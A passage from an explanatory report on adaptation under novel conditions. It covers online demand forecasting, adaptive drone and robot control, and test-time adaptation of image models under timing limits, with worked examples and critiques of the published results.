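Even the faster correction can't help on the first day, which may be when the power runs short. Online learning is better suited to a lasting change, such as a pandemic lockdown that alters demand for months, because a poor first week is a small part of that period.

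The data can also mislead the learner. If the grid operator disconnects customers during a winter storm, the meters record how much power people received, which is less than they wanted. An online learner that treats those readings as a measure of demand would learn that extreme cold reduces demand, and its next forecast would be too low when the shortage is worst.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, argue that data from extreme periods are often too few and too late for reliable updates. They propose a model, AdaCNP, that leaves its parameters unchanged and looks for useful precedents. It works in four steps:

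1. A neural network converts a sample of past cases, each with its weather, calendar information and demand, into lists of numbers.
2. The model scores how similar each past case is to the day it has to forecast.
3. It combines the past cases into a weighted average, with the most similar cases counting most.
4. A second network turns that average and the new day's inputs into a forecast and a margin of uncertainty for each hour.

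Hu and colleagues call this few-shot adaptation, meaning adaptation from a handful of examples, but the examples come from the historical record rather than the event under way. Information about the current event reaches the model only through its inputs, which in one of the two datasets include the previous day's demand and a temperature forecast. The method therefore helps most if the record contains a similar event.

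They tested it on eight years of data from PJM, a US grid operator, and on data from 1985 to 1992 from a North American utility. To find extreme days, they compared each day's demand curve with those of the seven days before and after, and kept the days that differed most. A day could therefore qualify without extreme weather, perhaps because it was a public holiday.

The abstract reports a squared error 22% lower than that of the strongest competing model, but the detailed results show a smaller gain. On the PJM data, the error was 0.95, compared with 0.99 for a standard version that weights all past cases equally. This is a 4% improvement, and the margins of error overlap. On the older data, the errors were 0.10 and 0.11, an improvement of about 9%.

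The four competing models were of similar kinds, and none was an online learner or a grid operator's own forecast. The experiment therefore can't show whether looking up similar days works better than updating during the event. Hu and colleagues' argument against relying on updates is still plausible for the first day or two, when there is almost nothing to learn from.

### When learning requires trying things

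A demand forecasting model receives the actual demand whatever it predicted, but a controller receives data only on what happened after the action it took. If it closes a road, it gets no data on how traffic would have flowed with the road open. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, therefore depends on exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain.

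Suppose a controller has two possible responses to an emergency, and their average results differ by one standard deviation of the random variation. The controller has to try each response 8 times to identify the better one with about 98% confidence, or 32 times if the difference is half a standard deviation. If the worse response causes a crash one time in ten, 8 tries of it carry a 57% chance of at least one crash. Matthiesen and colleagues warn that trial actions can cause harm, and this problem is most serious here because the controller can't get the information any other way.

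Learning rules differ in how quickly they use this experience, but the evidence about which is best is mixed. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) found that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the choice of actions directly, adapted to changes faster than Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Hoang, Gupta and Harris, 2026) found the opposite on a different task, where ordinary neural networks made no progress with a policy-gradient method and only a much larger network trained with Q-learning did.

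### Fast updates don't bring data sooner

Hoang and colleagues' main result is the speed of their circuits for a reconfigurable chip, which make a prediction and update the network in 50–140 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), according to the chip design software. Systems that control quantum computers or fusion plasmas may need updates this fast, because conditions there can change within a microsecond and the data arrive just as quickly.

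The same paper shows that such fast updates help little when a system gathers experience slowly. In one test, the network learned to swing up a two-link pendulum by applying force at the joint between the links. The masses and lengths of the links changed at the start of every attempt. Each update took 70 nanoseconds, but the network needed about 300 attempts to solve the task.

In the standard version of this simulation, each step represents 0.2 seconds and an attempt lasts at most 500 steps. If the attempts averaged between 100 and 500 steps, all the updates took 2–11 milliseconds of computing. A real pendulum would have had to swing for 1.7–8.3 hours to provide the data, so a faster chip would have saved almost no time.

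The network learned the whole task over the 300 attempts, so a controller already trained to swing the pendulum might adjust to one new set of links much sooner.

Another test gave online learning favourable conditions. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the images then rotated slowly, eventually by nearly 230°. The network that kept learning stayed at about 80% accuracy, while a frozen copy fell to about 20%. The images turned by only 0.005° at each step, so the network received 200 correctly labelled images for each degree of rotation, which is far more warning than a sudden extreme gives.

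### Unstable updates

Extreme inputs can make online learning unstable even when the step size has worked well for years. The toy model from earlier, demand = *a* + *b* × temperature, shows why. When its forecast is wrong by *e*, online gradient descent changes *a* by η*e* and *b* by η*e* × temperature. After the update, the error at that same temperature is:

new error = *e* × [1 − η × (1 + temperature²)]

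With a step size of 0.005, an update on a 15 °C day multiplies the error by −0.13, which removes most of it. On a 40 °C day, it multiplies the error by −7. A forecast that was 100 megawatts too low becomes 700 too high, and another update at 40 °C would make it 4,900 too low. Rescaling the temperatures reduces the problem but may not remove it, since an extreme value is still far from the average. Designers can limit the size of each update, but learning then takes more observations.

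Hoang and colleagues identify the same weakness in ordinary neural networks, where larger inputs produce larger updates. Their alternative, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, builds its predictions from adjustable curves made of short overlapping pieces. Input size doesn't affect update size in the same way, and each input changes only a few pieces, which in two of their designs means 4 of the 13 coefficients in each curve.

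The test was a curve-fitting task in which the correct curve changed abruptly twice in 1,500 steps. With low-precision arithmetic, the new network had a total error of 13.2, compared with 97.6 for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters and 48.3 for one about 25 times larger.

Local updates have a drawback when inputs break records. Hoang and colleagues' chip covers a fixed range of inputs and treats any input outside that range as if it were at the edge. If a demand model of this type covered temperatures up to 40 °C, it would give the same forecast for 41 °C and 50 °C. Even within the range, what the model learns at one temperature may not carry over to a slightly higher one it hasn't been trained on.

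### Forgetting

Training a model on an extreme can make it less accurate in ordinary conditions, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the toy model, any update that raises the forecast for a 40 °C day also raises the forecast for a 10 °C day by a quarter as much. If the company corrects a forecast that was 2,000 megawatts too low at 40 °C, its forecast for the next 10 °C day becomes about 500 megawatts too high.

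Hoang and colleagues argue that local updates reduce forgetting because they leave the rest of each curve unchanged. That follows from the design, but they measured only performance on current data, not how much of the earlier learning survives.

A simpler protection is to save the old parameters before the event and restore them afterwards. The company then has to detect when the heatwave ends as well as when it begins. It should also keep the heatwave parameters, because they may be its only record of how people use power at that temperature.

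## How fast do robots and aircraft adapt to conditions they have not met?

Drones can adjust to a new wind, a heavier load or a weak rotor in between a fraction of a second and about 15 seconds, and a damaged robot can find a new way to move in under two minutes. The fastest systems estimate only a few unknown numbers in flight, because their designers worked out beforehand how those numbers affect the aircraft. This preparation also limits the systems, and most of the "unseen" conditions in published tests are stronger versions of conditions the system had trained on.

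### How adaptive control works

A controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. A simple feedback controller pushes a drone back towards its target with a force proportional to how far away the drone is. In a steady wind, the drone settles slightly downwind of the target, because the controller only pushes when the drone is off target. An adaptive controller also estimates the force pushing the drone off target and cancels it.

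Suppose wind pushes a drone sideways with an unknown acceleration *a*. The controller knows what acceleration the motors should have produced, and a sensor measures the actual one. The difference, *y*, is a noisy measurement of *a*. Fifty times a second, the controller updates its estimate *â*:

new *â* = old *â* + 0.1 × (*y* − old *â*)

It then subtracts *â* from the next command. This is the weighted average from the electricity example. At 50 readings a second, it removes 90% of the error in 0.44 seconds.

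One number is rarely enough, because the force of the air also depends on how the drone is moving. Engineers therefore describe the unknown force as a sum of patterns:

force = *a*₁ × pattern 1 + *a*₂ × pattern 2 + …

One pattern might be a constant push and another a drag that grows with speed. The controller estimates only the coefficients *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. O'Connell and colleagues point out that good patterns are hard to find. Deriving them from physics takes a lot of work and often gives inaccurate results, while using many random patterns slows adaptation.

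### The X-15 accident

The X-15, a rocket plane that reached Mach 6.7, was one of the first aircraft with adaptive control, though only the third X-15 had the system. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* describes how that plane went out of control on 15 November 1967, at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly five times the speed of sound, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

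The adaptive system had worked on earlier flights. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the accident began with an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, and the control system then contributed to the loss. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's abnormal behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the controller. They also designed a replacement controller that they could prove was stable.

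Adaptation can make an aircraft unstable because it adds a second feedback loop. The controller adjusts itself in response to motion that it also influences, so a bad estimate can cause movements that make the next estimate worse. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes how hard lessons about the trade-off between stability and performance led researchers to focus on adaptive controllers with guaranteed stability. NASA later used ideas from the X-15's design in an adaptive system for its Space Launch System rocket.

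### Neural-Fly: learning the patterns beforehand

Neural-Fly dates from 2022 and newer systems have since appeared, but it shows especially clearly which work happens before a flight and which happens during it. O'Connell and colleagues learned the patterns from data. Their drone flew random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 metres a second. These 12 minutes of flight gave 36,000 readings of the force that the standard equations of flight left unexplained. They modelled that force as:

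force ≈ φ(motion of the drone) × *a*(wind)

Here φ is a neural network that supplies patterns shared by every wind, and *a* is a list of 12 coefficients that differ from wind to wind. Training repeated three steps:

1. Pick one wind and find the coefficients that best fit one batch of its data, using the current patterns.
2. Improve the patterns so that, with those coefficients, they also fit a second batch from the same wind.
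3. Train another network to identify the wind from the patterns alone, and penalise the first network when this succeeds.

The first two steps are a form of meta-learning, which means training on many varied tasks so that a model can adjust to a new one from little data. They mimic what the controller will do in flight. Because a drone leans into the wind, φ could infer the wind from the lean and build it into the patterns, which might then be wrong in a new wind. The third step addresses this problem. All the training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

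During flight, the network stays fixed while the controller updates the coefficients 50 times a second. Each update reduces the error in the predicted force, reduces the drone's distance from its intended path, and pulls the coefficients gently towards zero so that they don't drift when the data contain little information. Coefficients that are more uncertain change faster. Each update takes about 3 milliseconds on a computer the size of a credit card.

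O'Connell and colleagues tested the drone on a figure-of-eight course with a lap time of 6.28 seconds. These are some of its average distances from the intended path, in centimetres:

| Wind (metres a second) | Conventional controller | Adaptive, without learned patterns | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
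| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 28.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

The learned patterns reduced the error by 42% in still air and by 22% at 12.1 metres a second, twice the strongest training wind. INDI, another adaptive controller without learned patterns, had an average error of 10.1 cm in that wind, not much higher than Neural-Fly's.

The tests in steady wind show little about how fast a controller adapts, because every controller flew a warm-up lap first and had about six seconds to adjust. The test in varying wind is better evidence, because the wind speed changed by up to 2.4 metres per second every second. In that test, the learned patterns reduced the error by 43%, though the network had trained only on steady winds.

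The remaining error matters when space is tight. The same 85 cm wide drone flew through 110 cm wide gates with about 10 cm to spare in winds of around 3 metres a second. At 12.1 metres a second, its average error on the figure-of-eight would have used up nearly all of that margin.

O'Connell and colleagues also proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than:

*C*₁ × (error in the patterns) + *C*₂ × (measurement noise) + *C*₃ × (λ × size of *a* + rate of change of *a*)

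Each quantity in brackets takes its worst value during the flight, the *C*s are constants, and λ is the strength of the pull towards zero. Under the theorem, moderate errors in the patterns can't make the drone's position error grow without limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy in a new wind, because nobody knows beforehand how wrong the patterns will be there. It also assumes the motors can deliver whatever force the controller commands, and O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near the motors' limits needs more research.

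### Adapting through memory

RAPTOR is a policy, a program that chooses actions from observations. It is a small recurrent neural network, meaning it carries a memory of 16 numbers from each step to the next. Its 2,084 parameters are fixed, and it doesn't calculate coefficients in flight.

Eschmann and colleagues trained it in two stages. They first trained a separate teacher policy for each of their 1,000 simulated drones, giving the teachers information that most real drones lack, such as the exact motor speeds and the random force acting on the drone. They then trained a single student network to copy the right teacher's commands for each drone, with no information about which drone it was flying. The student could do this only by inferring the drone's characteristics from its recent commands and their effects. For instance, if doubling a command quadruples the acceleration, the student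 can infer how the motors respond. The teachers took about 34 hours to train on a laptop, and the student took about two more.

The 16 numbers in the memory contain an estimate of the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio (its maximum thrust divided by its weight), although nobody had trained the network to produce one. A simple linear formula could recover the ratio from these numbers, accounting for 95% of the variation between drones. The estimate moved into the right range quickly and then kept improving. Each training step lasted 10 milliseconds, so adaptation "within milliseconds" uses very few readings and is only approximate at first.

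In one test of how fast RAPTOR adapts, a pilot accelerated a drone to 4.5 metres a second and then switched RAPTOR on with an empty memory. It had to identify the drone while stopping it, and it succeeded. RAPTOR also flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one of them, its average tracking error was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy trained specifically for that drone.

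In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for fast flight between waypoints with a weak rotor. One network condenses recent flight data into six numbers, and another uses those numbers to choose commands 100 times a second. Neither network changes in flight. In training, one rotor lost between 10% and 50% of its maximum thrust.

MAVEN finished more than 70% of 100 random simulated courses with a 60% loss, which was just outside the training range. A policy trained on the same range of faults, but without a summary of recent flight, finished 31%. With losses of up to 45%, that simpler policy still finished more than 96% of the courses, though more slowly, so adaptation made the biggest difference to survival at the 60% loss.

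On a real drone, the researchers replaced one propeller with a smaller one that reduced the rotor's thrust at hover by about 70%. MAVEN completed both test courses. The weak propeller was in place before takeoff, so this didn't test a sudden rotor failure at speed. In another experiment, they attached magnets to the drone while it hovered, increasing its mass from 330 to 440 and then 550 grams. It flew a seven-waypoint course at each mass without landing, in 2.7 to 3.5 seconds.

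### Changing more of the controller in flight

A system can be less dependent on its original patterns if it changes them in flight. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation*, a paper from June by a different Zhou, represent the unknown force as a sum of 25 waves. In simplified form:

force ≈ average over the 25 waves of α × cos(σ × *w*·*z* + *b*)

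Here *z* describes the drone's current motion and commands, and *w* and *b* are random numbers fixed in advance. Each α gives the strength of a wave in three directions, for a total of 75 numbers, and σ sets how rapidly the waves vary. The method updates every α and σ at each control step, so it changes the waves' shapes as well as their strengths. The policy receives these estimates as inputs. It trained in 50 seconds on a graphics processor, using random values of α and σ to represent different disturbances.

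The updates reduced a real drone's error from 15.2 to 6.7 cm when it carried a swinging load equal to 20% of its weight, and from 10.8 to 8.8 cm in a wind of 1.5 to 2.5 metres a second. Most of the benefit came from updating α, and updating σ as well lowered the error by only a further 4–10%. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas used a step size on the real drone that was a fifth of the one in simulation, to avoid overreacting to noisy data.

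In *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization*, Preiss, Xie and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm called M-GAPS to adjust ten gains, which set how strongly a drone reacts to errors in its position, speed and tilt. At each step, M-GAPS uses an approximate model of the drone to calculate how the gains have contributed to the current error, then changes them slightly to reduce it, without estimating any forces.

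M-GAPS updates the drone's controller gains 500 times a second on a tiny onboard chip, but takes about ten seconds to adapt. When Preiss and colleagues started the drone with half the gains that an expert had chosen over several days of tuning, it flew almost as well as with the expert's settings after 8 to 12 seconds, or 4,000 to 6,000 updates. In another test, they attached a cardboard sail to the drone and switched a row of fans on or off every 12 seconds. Some gains shifted each time, and the drone followed its path much more closely than with the expert's fixed settings. M-GAPS also reduced the tracking error of a small off-road car about fivefold in ten seconds.

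Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, went further and retrained the whole policy during flight. Their system runs three processes side by side:

- The drone flies with the latest policy and records its motion 50 times a second.
- Every 3 seconds, a neural network learns from the last few seconds of flight how the real motion differs from a simple simulator's predictions.
- Every 5 seconds, the policy trains for about 1.5 seconds in the corrected simulator, and the drone then switches to the new version.

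Pan and colleagues report that their drone adapts within 5 seconds of training, which is the total computing time for three policy updates. The updates start 5 seconds apart, so the drone has to fly for about 15 seconds to complete all three. The calculations ran on a powerful computer on the ground, which sent the drone its commands.

The main results come from simulation, with a constant push of 2 metres per second squared along each of the three axes. The retrained policy hovered 10.5 cm from its target on average, 81% closer than an adaptive controller that plans ahead using an estimate of the disturbance and 55% closer than DATT, a policy trained with random pushes. These figures compare final accuracy, which Pan and colleagues' method reached after about 30 seconds and the other two after about 10. In a test on a real drone, with its mass increased from 190 to 260 grams and wind from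 a fan, the policy adapted in two or three updates.

If conditions change again quickly, the policy spends much of the flight not yet adapted to them. In another simulation, a weaker push reversed direction every 15 seconds, and the policy needed up to two updates, or about 10 seconds, to adapt to each reversal.

### Why adaptation can be so fast

| System | What changes in flight | How often | Evidence of speed |
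|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 16 numbers in memory | Every step | Stopped an unfamiliar drone after being switched on at 4.5 metres a second |
| MAVEN | 6 numbers | 100 times a second | Flew courses of about 3 seconds after its mass changed |
| Neural-Fly | 12 coefficients | 50 times a second | Followed wind that rose and fell every 6.3 seconds |
| Wave method | 76 numbers | Every step | Average error of 4 cm in 10-second simulated flights with a disturbance that changed halfway |
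| M-GAPS | 10 gains | 500 times a second | About 10 seconds |
| Learning on the Fly | Two kinds of neural network | Every 3 to 5 seconds | 10 to 15 seconds |

M-GAPS makes the most frequent updates in the table but is one of the slowest to adapt, so update frequency is a poor guide to adaptation speed. Speed depends more on how directly each reading reflects the quantity the system has to learn. An accelerometer measures the effect of a gust almost immediately, but a badly chosen gain shows up only in the drone's later path, so M-GAPS needs data from a longer stretch of flight.

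The number of unknowns also affects how fast a system can adapt. A force reading has three components, so estimating 12 coefficients takes at least four readings, or 0.08 seconds at 50 readings a second. It takes longer in practice because real data are noisy and consecutive readings are similar, but it can still be quick. Pan and colleagues' policy has roughly 270,000 parameters, and five seconds of flight provide only 250 readings. Their method works because it uses the readings to correct the simulator, where the policy can then easily get much more practice. Each update includes 45,000 simulated steps, equal to 15 minutes of flight.

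Most of the other systems did the bulk of their learning before takeoff, so in flight they only had to identify the current wind, drone or fault within a familiar family.

### How new were the "unseen" conditions?

| System | What it had prepared for | Its hardest or most unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | Steady wind up to 6.1 metres a second | Steady wind of 12.1 metres a second |
| RAPTOR | Thrust-to-weight ratios of 1.5 to 5, with four identical rotors | A ratio of about 12, in simulation; a real drone with mismatched propellers |
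| MAVEN | One rotor up to 50% weaker; mass up to 500 grams | One rotor about 70% weaker; mass of 550 grams |
| Wave method | Random combinations of its 25 waves | Gusts, swinging loads and flight close to a surface |
| M-GAPS | Expert's gains for small disturbances | Strong wind on a sail; 60% extra mass |
| Learning on the Fly | No disturbance | A strong constant push, in simulation; extra mass and a fan on a real drone |

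The strongest wind in Neural-Fly's test pushed the drone about four times as hard as any in its training data, because air resistance rises roughly with the square of wind speed. But the drone and the type of disturbance were the same as in training. MAVEN likewise handled a more severe version of a fault it had trained on, and its tests don't show whether it could handle two weak rotors or a broken frame.

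For RAPTOR, "unseen" mostly means the exact drone was absent from training. Nine of the ten real drones were within the training range on the characteristics that matter, and the tenth had a flexible frame. RAPTOR still flew well with mismatched propellers, which were a new kind of condition because every training drone had four identical rotors.

RAPTOR kept control of the drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, far above the training limit of 5. The drone could still follow fast paths, but Eschmann and colleagues describe its height error as substantial, without giving a figure. When they limited its thrust to a ratio of 5, it followed its path very well. The policy therefore stayed stable outside its training range but lost accuracy, mainly in height, which depends most on thrust.

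The wave method can represent disturbance shapes that were not specifically included in training, but it keeps its estimates of α and σ within set limits. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas did not try to handle values outside the training range. They suggest detecting such cases and retraining quickly, as Pan and colleagues do.

Pan and colleagues' system is the strongest example of handling unseen disturbances, because its original policy had trained with none. After retraining, it was less accurate than DATT within the range of pushes DATT had trained with, which was up to 1 metre per second squared along each axis. With a push of half that limit, the average error on a circular path was 13.5 cm for the retrained policy and 4 cm for DATT. With a push of twice the limit, DATT crashed and the retrained policy had an error of 35 cm. Retraining therefore worked better outside DATT's training range, provided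 that the drone did not crash before it could retrain.

### What adaptation can't overcome

A perfect estimate of the wind is no help if the motors are too weak to resist it. A drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of *r* can resist a sideways acceleration of at most:

*g* × √(*r*² − 1)

without losing height, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If *r* is 1.75, the limit is 14 metres per second squared. A load that adds 60% to the drone's mass reduces *r* to 1.09 and the limit to 4.3. Preiss and colleagues ran into this problem when they added 60% to their drone's mass. It was so close to its maximum thrust that they had it fly in a flat circle, which needs little extra.

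The same reasoning applies to MAVEN's rotor fault. A standard drone can hover level without spinning only if its four rotors push equally, so each must lift a quarter of the weight. MAVEN's drone had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 3.5, so a healthy rotor could lift 0.875 times the drone's weight. After a 70% loss it could lift 0.26 times the weight, barely more than the 0.25 it needed. If the loss exceeded about 71%, no estimate could restore a normal hover, and the drone would need a different way of flying.

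A drone's motion may also provide too little data to estimate an unknown force. Suppose the force is *a*₁ + *a*₂ × speed. While the drone hovers, its speed is zero, so its data contain no information about *a*₂. If the estimate of *a*₂ is wrong by 0.3, the predicted push will be wrong by 3 metres per second squared once the drone reaches 10 metres a second. Extra manoeuvres would provide the missing information, but they take the drone off its path. Neural-Fly's stability proof doesn't require such manoeuvres, but a stable drone can still have incorrect coefficients. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas warn that their method could suffer from "bursting", a sudden spell of bad behaviour that can occur after estimates drift during uninformative motion. They didn't observe it.

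Readings can mislead a system even when they contain plenty of information. RAPTOR receives the drone's speed relative to its intended path. If the path suddenly speeds up, the readings look as if the drone had extremely powerful motors or gravity had become stronger. Eschmann and colleagues reduced this confusion by including moving targets in half the training flights.

Delays cause similar trouble. Some of RAPTOR's drones bobbed slowly up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the motion in simulation when they delayed the speed readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. RAPTOR estimates a drone's strength by comparing its commands with the changes in speed that follow, and a delay distorts that comparison. Adding accelerometer data greatly reduced the bobbing. Neural-Fly had total delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds from its code and communications, which O'Connell and colleagues identify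 as one of the main obstacles to greater accuracy.

Finally, the drone may crash before its estimate settles. In Pan and colleagues' test with the strong push, the drone hovered 1.2 metres from its target under the original policy. It could have hit an obstacle one metre away in that direction before the first update, five seconds into the flight. Even with RAPTOR, a hovering drone that the researchers struck hard enough to tilt by more than 90° regained control but lost height. A drone falls 1.2 metres in half a second without lift, so the same blow near the ground could have ended in a crash.

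### Robots with damaged bodies

A robot on the ground can often experiment, because a failed step may do little harm. Robots usually handle damage by diagnosing the fault and then choosing a plan that engineers prepared for it, which works only for faults the engineers foresaw. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes an alternative in which the robot searches for a way of moving that still works, without identifying the fault.

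The robot starts with a large store of possible behaviours and estimates of how well each one should work. After damage, it tries a promising behaviour, uses the result to update its estimates for similar ones, and repeats until one works well enough. This takes less than two minutes, whereas some earlier trial-and-error methods needed 5 to 10 minutes to tune only two parameters.

In many such experiments, a person returns the robot to its starting position after each trial, but nobody could do that in a collapsed building. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) presents a method that works without these resets. It generates hundreds of behaviours in advance with a simulator of the undamaged robot, then learns how the damage has changed their effects while the robot continues its task. Without human help, the damaged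 robots recovered most of their ability to move among obstacles, whereas other reinforcement learning methods can take hours on complex robots.

As with the drones, preparation shortened the later search. These robots had no examples of the damage in their training data, but they had many ways of moving to choose from. Adapting depended on at least one of these still working after the damage.

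## Does adjusting a perception model during use help when answers are due at once?

Adjusting a perception model during use can help if the adjustment takes little computation or the system has spare computing power. Recalculating some averages inside an image recognition model improves its accuracy even when images arrive as fast as the model can process them. Methods that also retrain part of the model are more accurate when they have unlimited time, but with a tight deadline and a single processor, they often do worse than no adaptation.

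The drones in the previous section could measure the force of a gust, but a perception model processing camera images in fog gets no label in time to confirm that a grey shape is a pedestrian. Test-time adaptation therefore has to rely mostly on the images themselves.

### One update step

Each layer of an image recognition network calculates many features, which are numbers that respond to patterns such as edges and textures. Many networks then rescale each feature:

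output = γ × (feature − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and training sets the scale γ and the shift β. All four stay fixed in ordinary use.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather. Fog reduces the contrast, so the mean falls to 6 and the standard deviation to 1. A value of 8 is now a strong response, but normalizing it with the old statistics gives (8 − 10)/4 = −0.5, which later layers treat as below average. The new statistics give (8 − 6)/1 = 2. The simplest adaptation method, AdaBN, recalculates the mean and standard deviation for each batch (a group of images that the network processes together) and changes nothing else.

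Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further by also adjusting γ and β to make the network more confident. They measured confidence by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

The sum covers the probabilities *p* that the network gives to each possible answer. With two answers, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and complete certainty has zero. One step of Tent works like this:

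1. A batch arrives, and the network recalculates μ and σ as the images pass through each layer.
2. The network gives its answers for the batch.
3. The method calculates the average entropy of those answers and the gradient with respect to γ and β.
4. It changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. They make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

The last two stages run after the model gives its answers, so they help only the next batch. The first batch after a sudden change benefits only from the new averages.

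### When confidence makes things worse

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions tend to be right more often. But entropy is calculated without the correct answer, so lowering it can make a network more confident in a wrong one. Suppose a network assigns an image of a pedestrian in fog a 60% probability of "signpost" and 40% of "pedestrian". Moving to 90% "signpost" cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33 but makes the prediction worse. All the images in a batch share the same γ and β, so one such mistake does little harm if most of the other predictions are right, but the update can reinforce the mistakes if most are wrong. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

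The worst outcome is collapse. *ZeroSiam* (2025) explains that a network can minimise entropy by giving every image the same answer with complete certainty. Niu, Wu and colleagues recorded this on heavily corrupted images in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023). They traced it to certain images that produced very large gradients, after which the network gave more and more images the same label. Its entropy would then be close to zero, so a system that monitored only confidence would miss the failure.

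"Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World" proposes SAR, a method that ignores images for which the model's predictions have high entropy and favours parameter values where small changes have little effect on that entropy. If the average entropy falls too low, SAR restores the original parameters.

### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Most of this research uses ImageNet-C, a set of 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 1,000 object classes, with artificial corruption added. The 15 types of corruption include noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly identifies 76.1% of the original images but only about 18% of those corrupted at the highest severity.

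In the same researchers' tests with no time limit, AdaBN raised accuracy from 18% to 32%, Tent to 43%, and a newer method called CMF to 49%. These results assume that the next batch does not arrive until the update has finished, but a camera on a moving car keeps recording during the update.

### Testing at a fixed data rate

*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests in which data arrive at a fixed rate. A method that takes three times as long as the interval between batches can adapt to only every third batch. The most recently adapted version of the model is used to make predictions for the other batches.

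One study tested 15 methods for adapting a model during use, with images arriving at a fixed rate. Tent ran three times slower than the images arrived, MEMO 54 times slower, and DDA, which cleans up each image with a generative model, 810 times slower. The fixed rate raised SAR's error rate from 56.2% to 63.4%, which was worse than the 59.1% of SHOT, a simpler method from 2020.

Tent still reached 38% accuracy in this test, compared with 18% for the unadapted model and about 32% for AdaBN. But the main test assumes that a second copy of the model can run with no overhead while the first one updates, and small devices often don't have room for one.

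### Three kinds of time pressure

Sreeram and colleagues used a single model and set the limits in milliseconds. Their framework, Tempora, covers three situations:

- **Hard deadlines.** Batches arrive at fixed intervals. The system can hold the latest one while it is busy, but loses any that a newer batch replaces.
- **Value that falls with delay.** The system answers every batch, but an answer loses half its value when the wait reaches a set threshold.
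- **A limited total budget.** The system can spend only so much extra computing time on adaptation, perhaps to save a drone's battery. The model then continues with its parameters frozen.

These are the scores under the strictest version of each, where 100 would mean that every answer was correct and on time:

| Method | Batches every 40 ms | Half value at 50 ms | One second of extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
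| No adaptation | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| AdaBN | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| CMF | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

The core study compared nine methods on 15 types of corruption under 16 time limits, for a total of 240 timed comparisons. CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions without a time limit, but it lost 211 of the timed comparisons and did worse than no adaptation in 79. ETA, which had won none of the untimed tests, won 103. Sreeram and colleagues then added other networks, datasets and hardware, including a Raspberry Pi, and found that untimed rankings still predicted timed performance poorly across a total of 11 methods and more than 750 evaluations.

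Speed matters much less when the system has more time to process each batch. When a batch arrived every 160 milliseconds, the timed and untimed rankings were almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.97. The average correlation was −0.19 when a batch arrived every 40 milliseconds.

### How accurate must a slow method be?

Under hard deadlines, a lost batch scores zero. If a method answers a share α of the batches with accuracy *a*, its overall score is α × *a*. An unadapted model that keeps up with the stream answers everything and scores its ordinary accuracy, *a*₀. Adaptation is therefore worthwhile only if α × *a* is greater than *a*₀, or:

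*a* > *a*₀/α

Suppose batches arrive every 100 milliseconds and a method needs 250 milliseconds for each. It starts the first batch at time zero and finishes at 250 milliseconds. It then takes the third batch, which arrived at 200 milliseconds, and finishes at 500, just as the sixth arrives. It has processed two of the first five batches, so α is 0.4 and its accuracy on those two must be more than 2.5 times the ordinary accuracy.

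If the unadapted model is right 18% of the time, the method needs to be right more than 45% of the time, which the best methods can just about reach. But on the images with altered brightness, the unadapted ResNet-50 is right 59% of the time, so the method would need 148%, which is impossible. A slow method is therefore worth considering only when the unadapted model is failing badly, as it might in an extreme event.

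In the strictest deadline test, Tent answered 41% of the batches and got 40.3% of those images right, for a score of 16.6. AdaBN answered 97% of the batches and got 31.7% of those images right. Tent's delay comes almost entirely from its update. It produces its answers in 41 milliseconds, compared with 39 for the unadapted model, but then spends another 56 milliseconds changing γ and β while new batches arrive.

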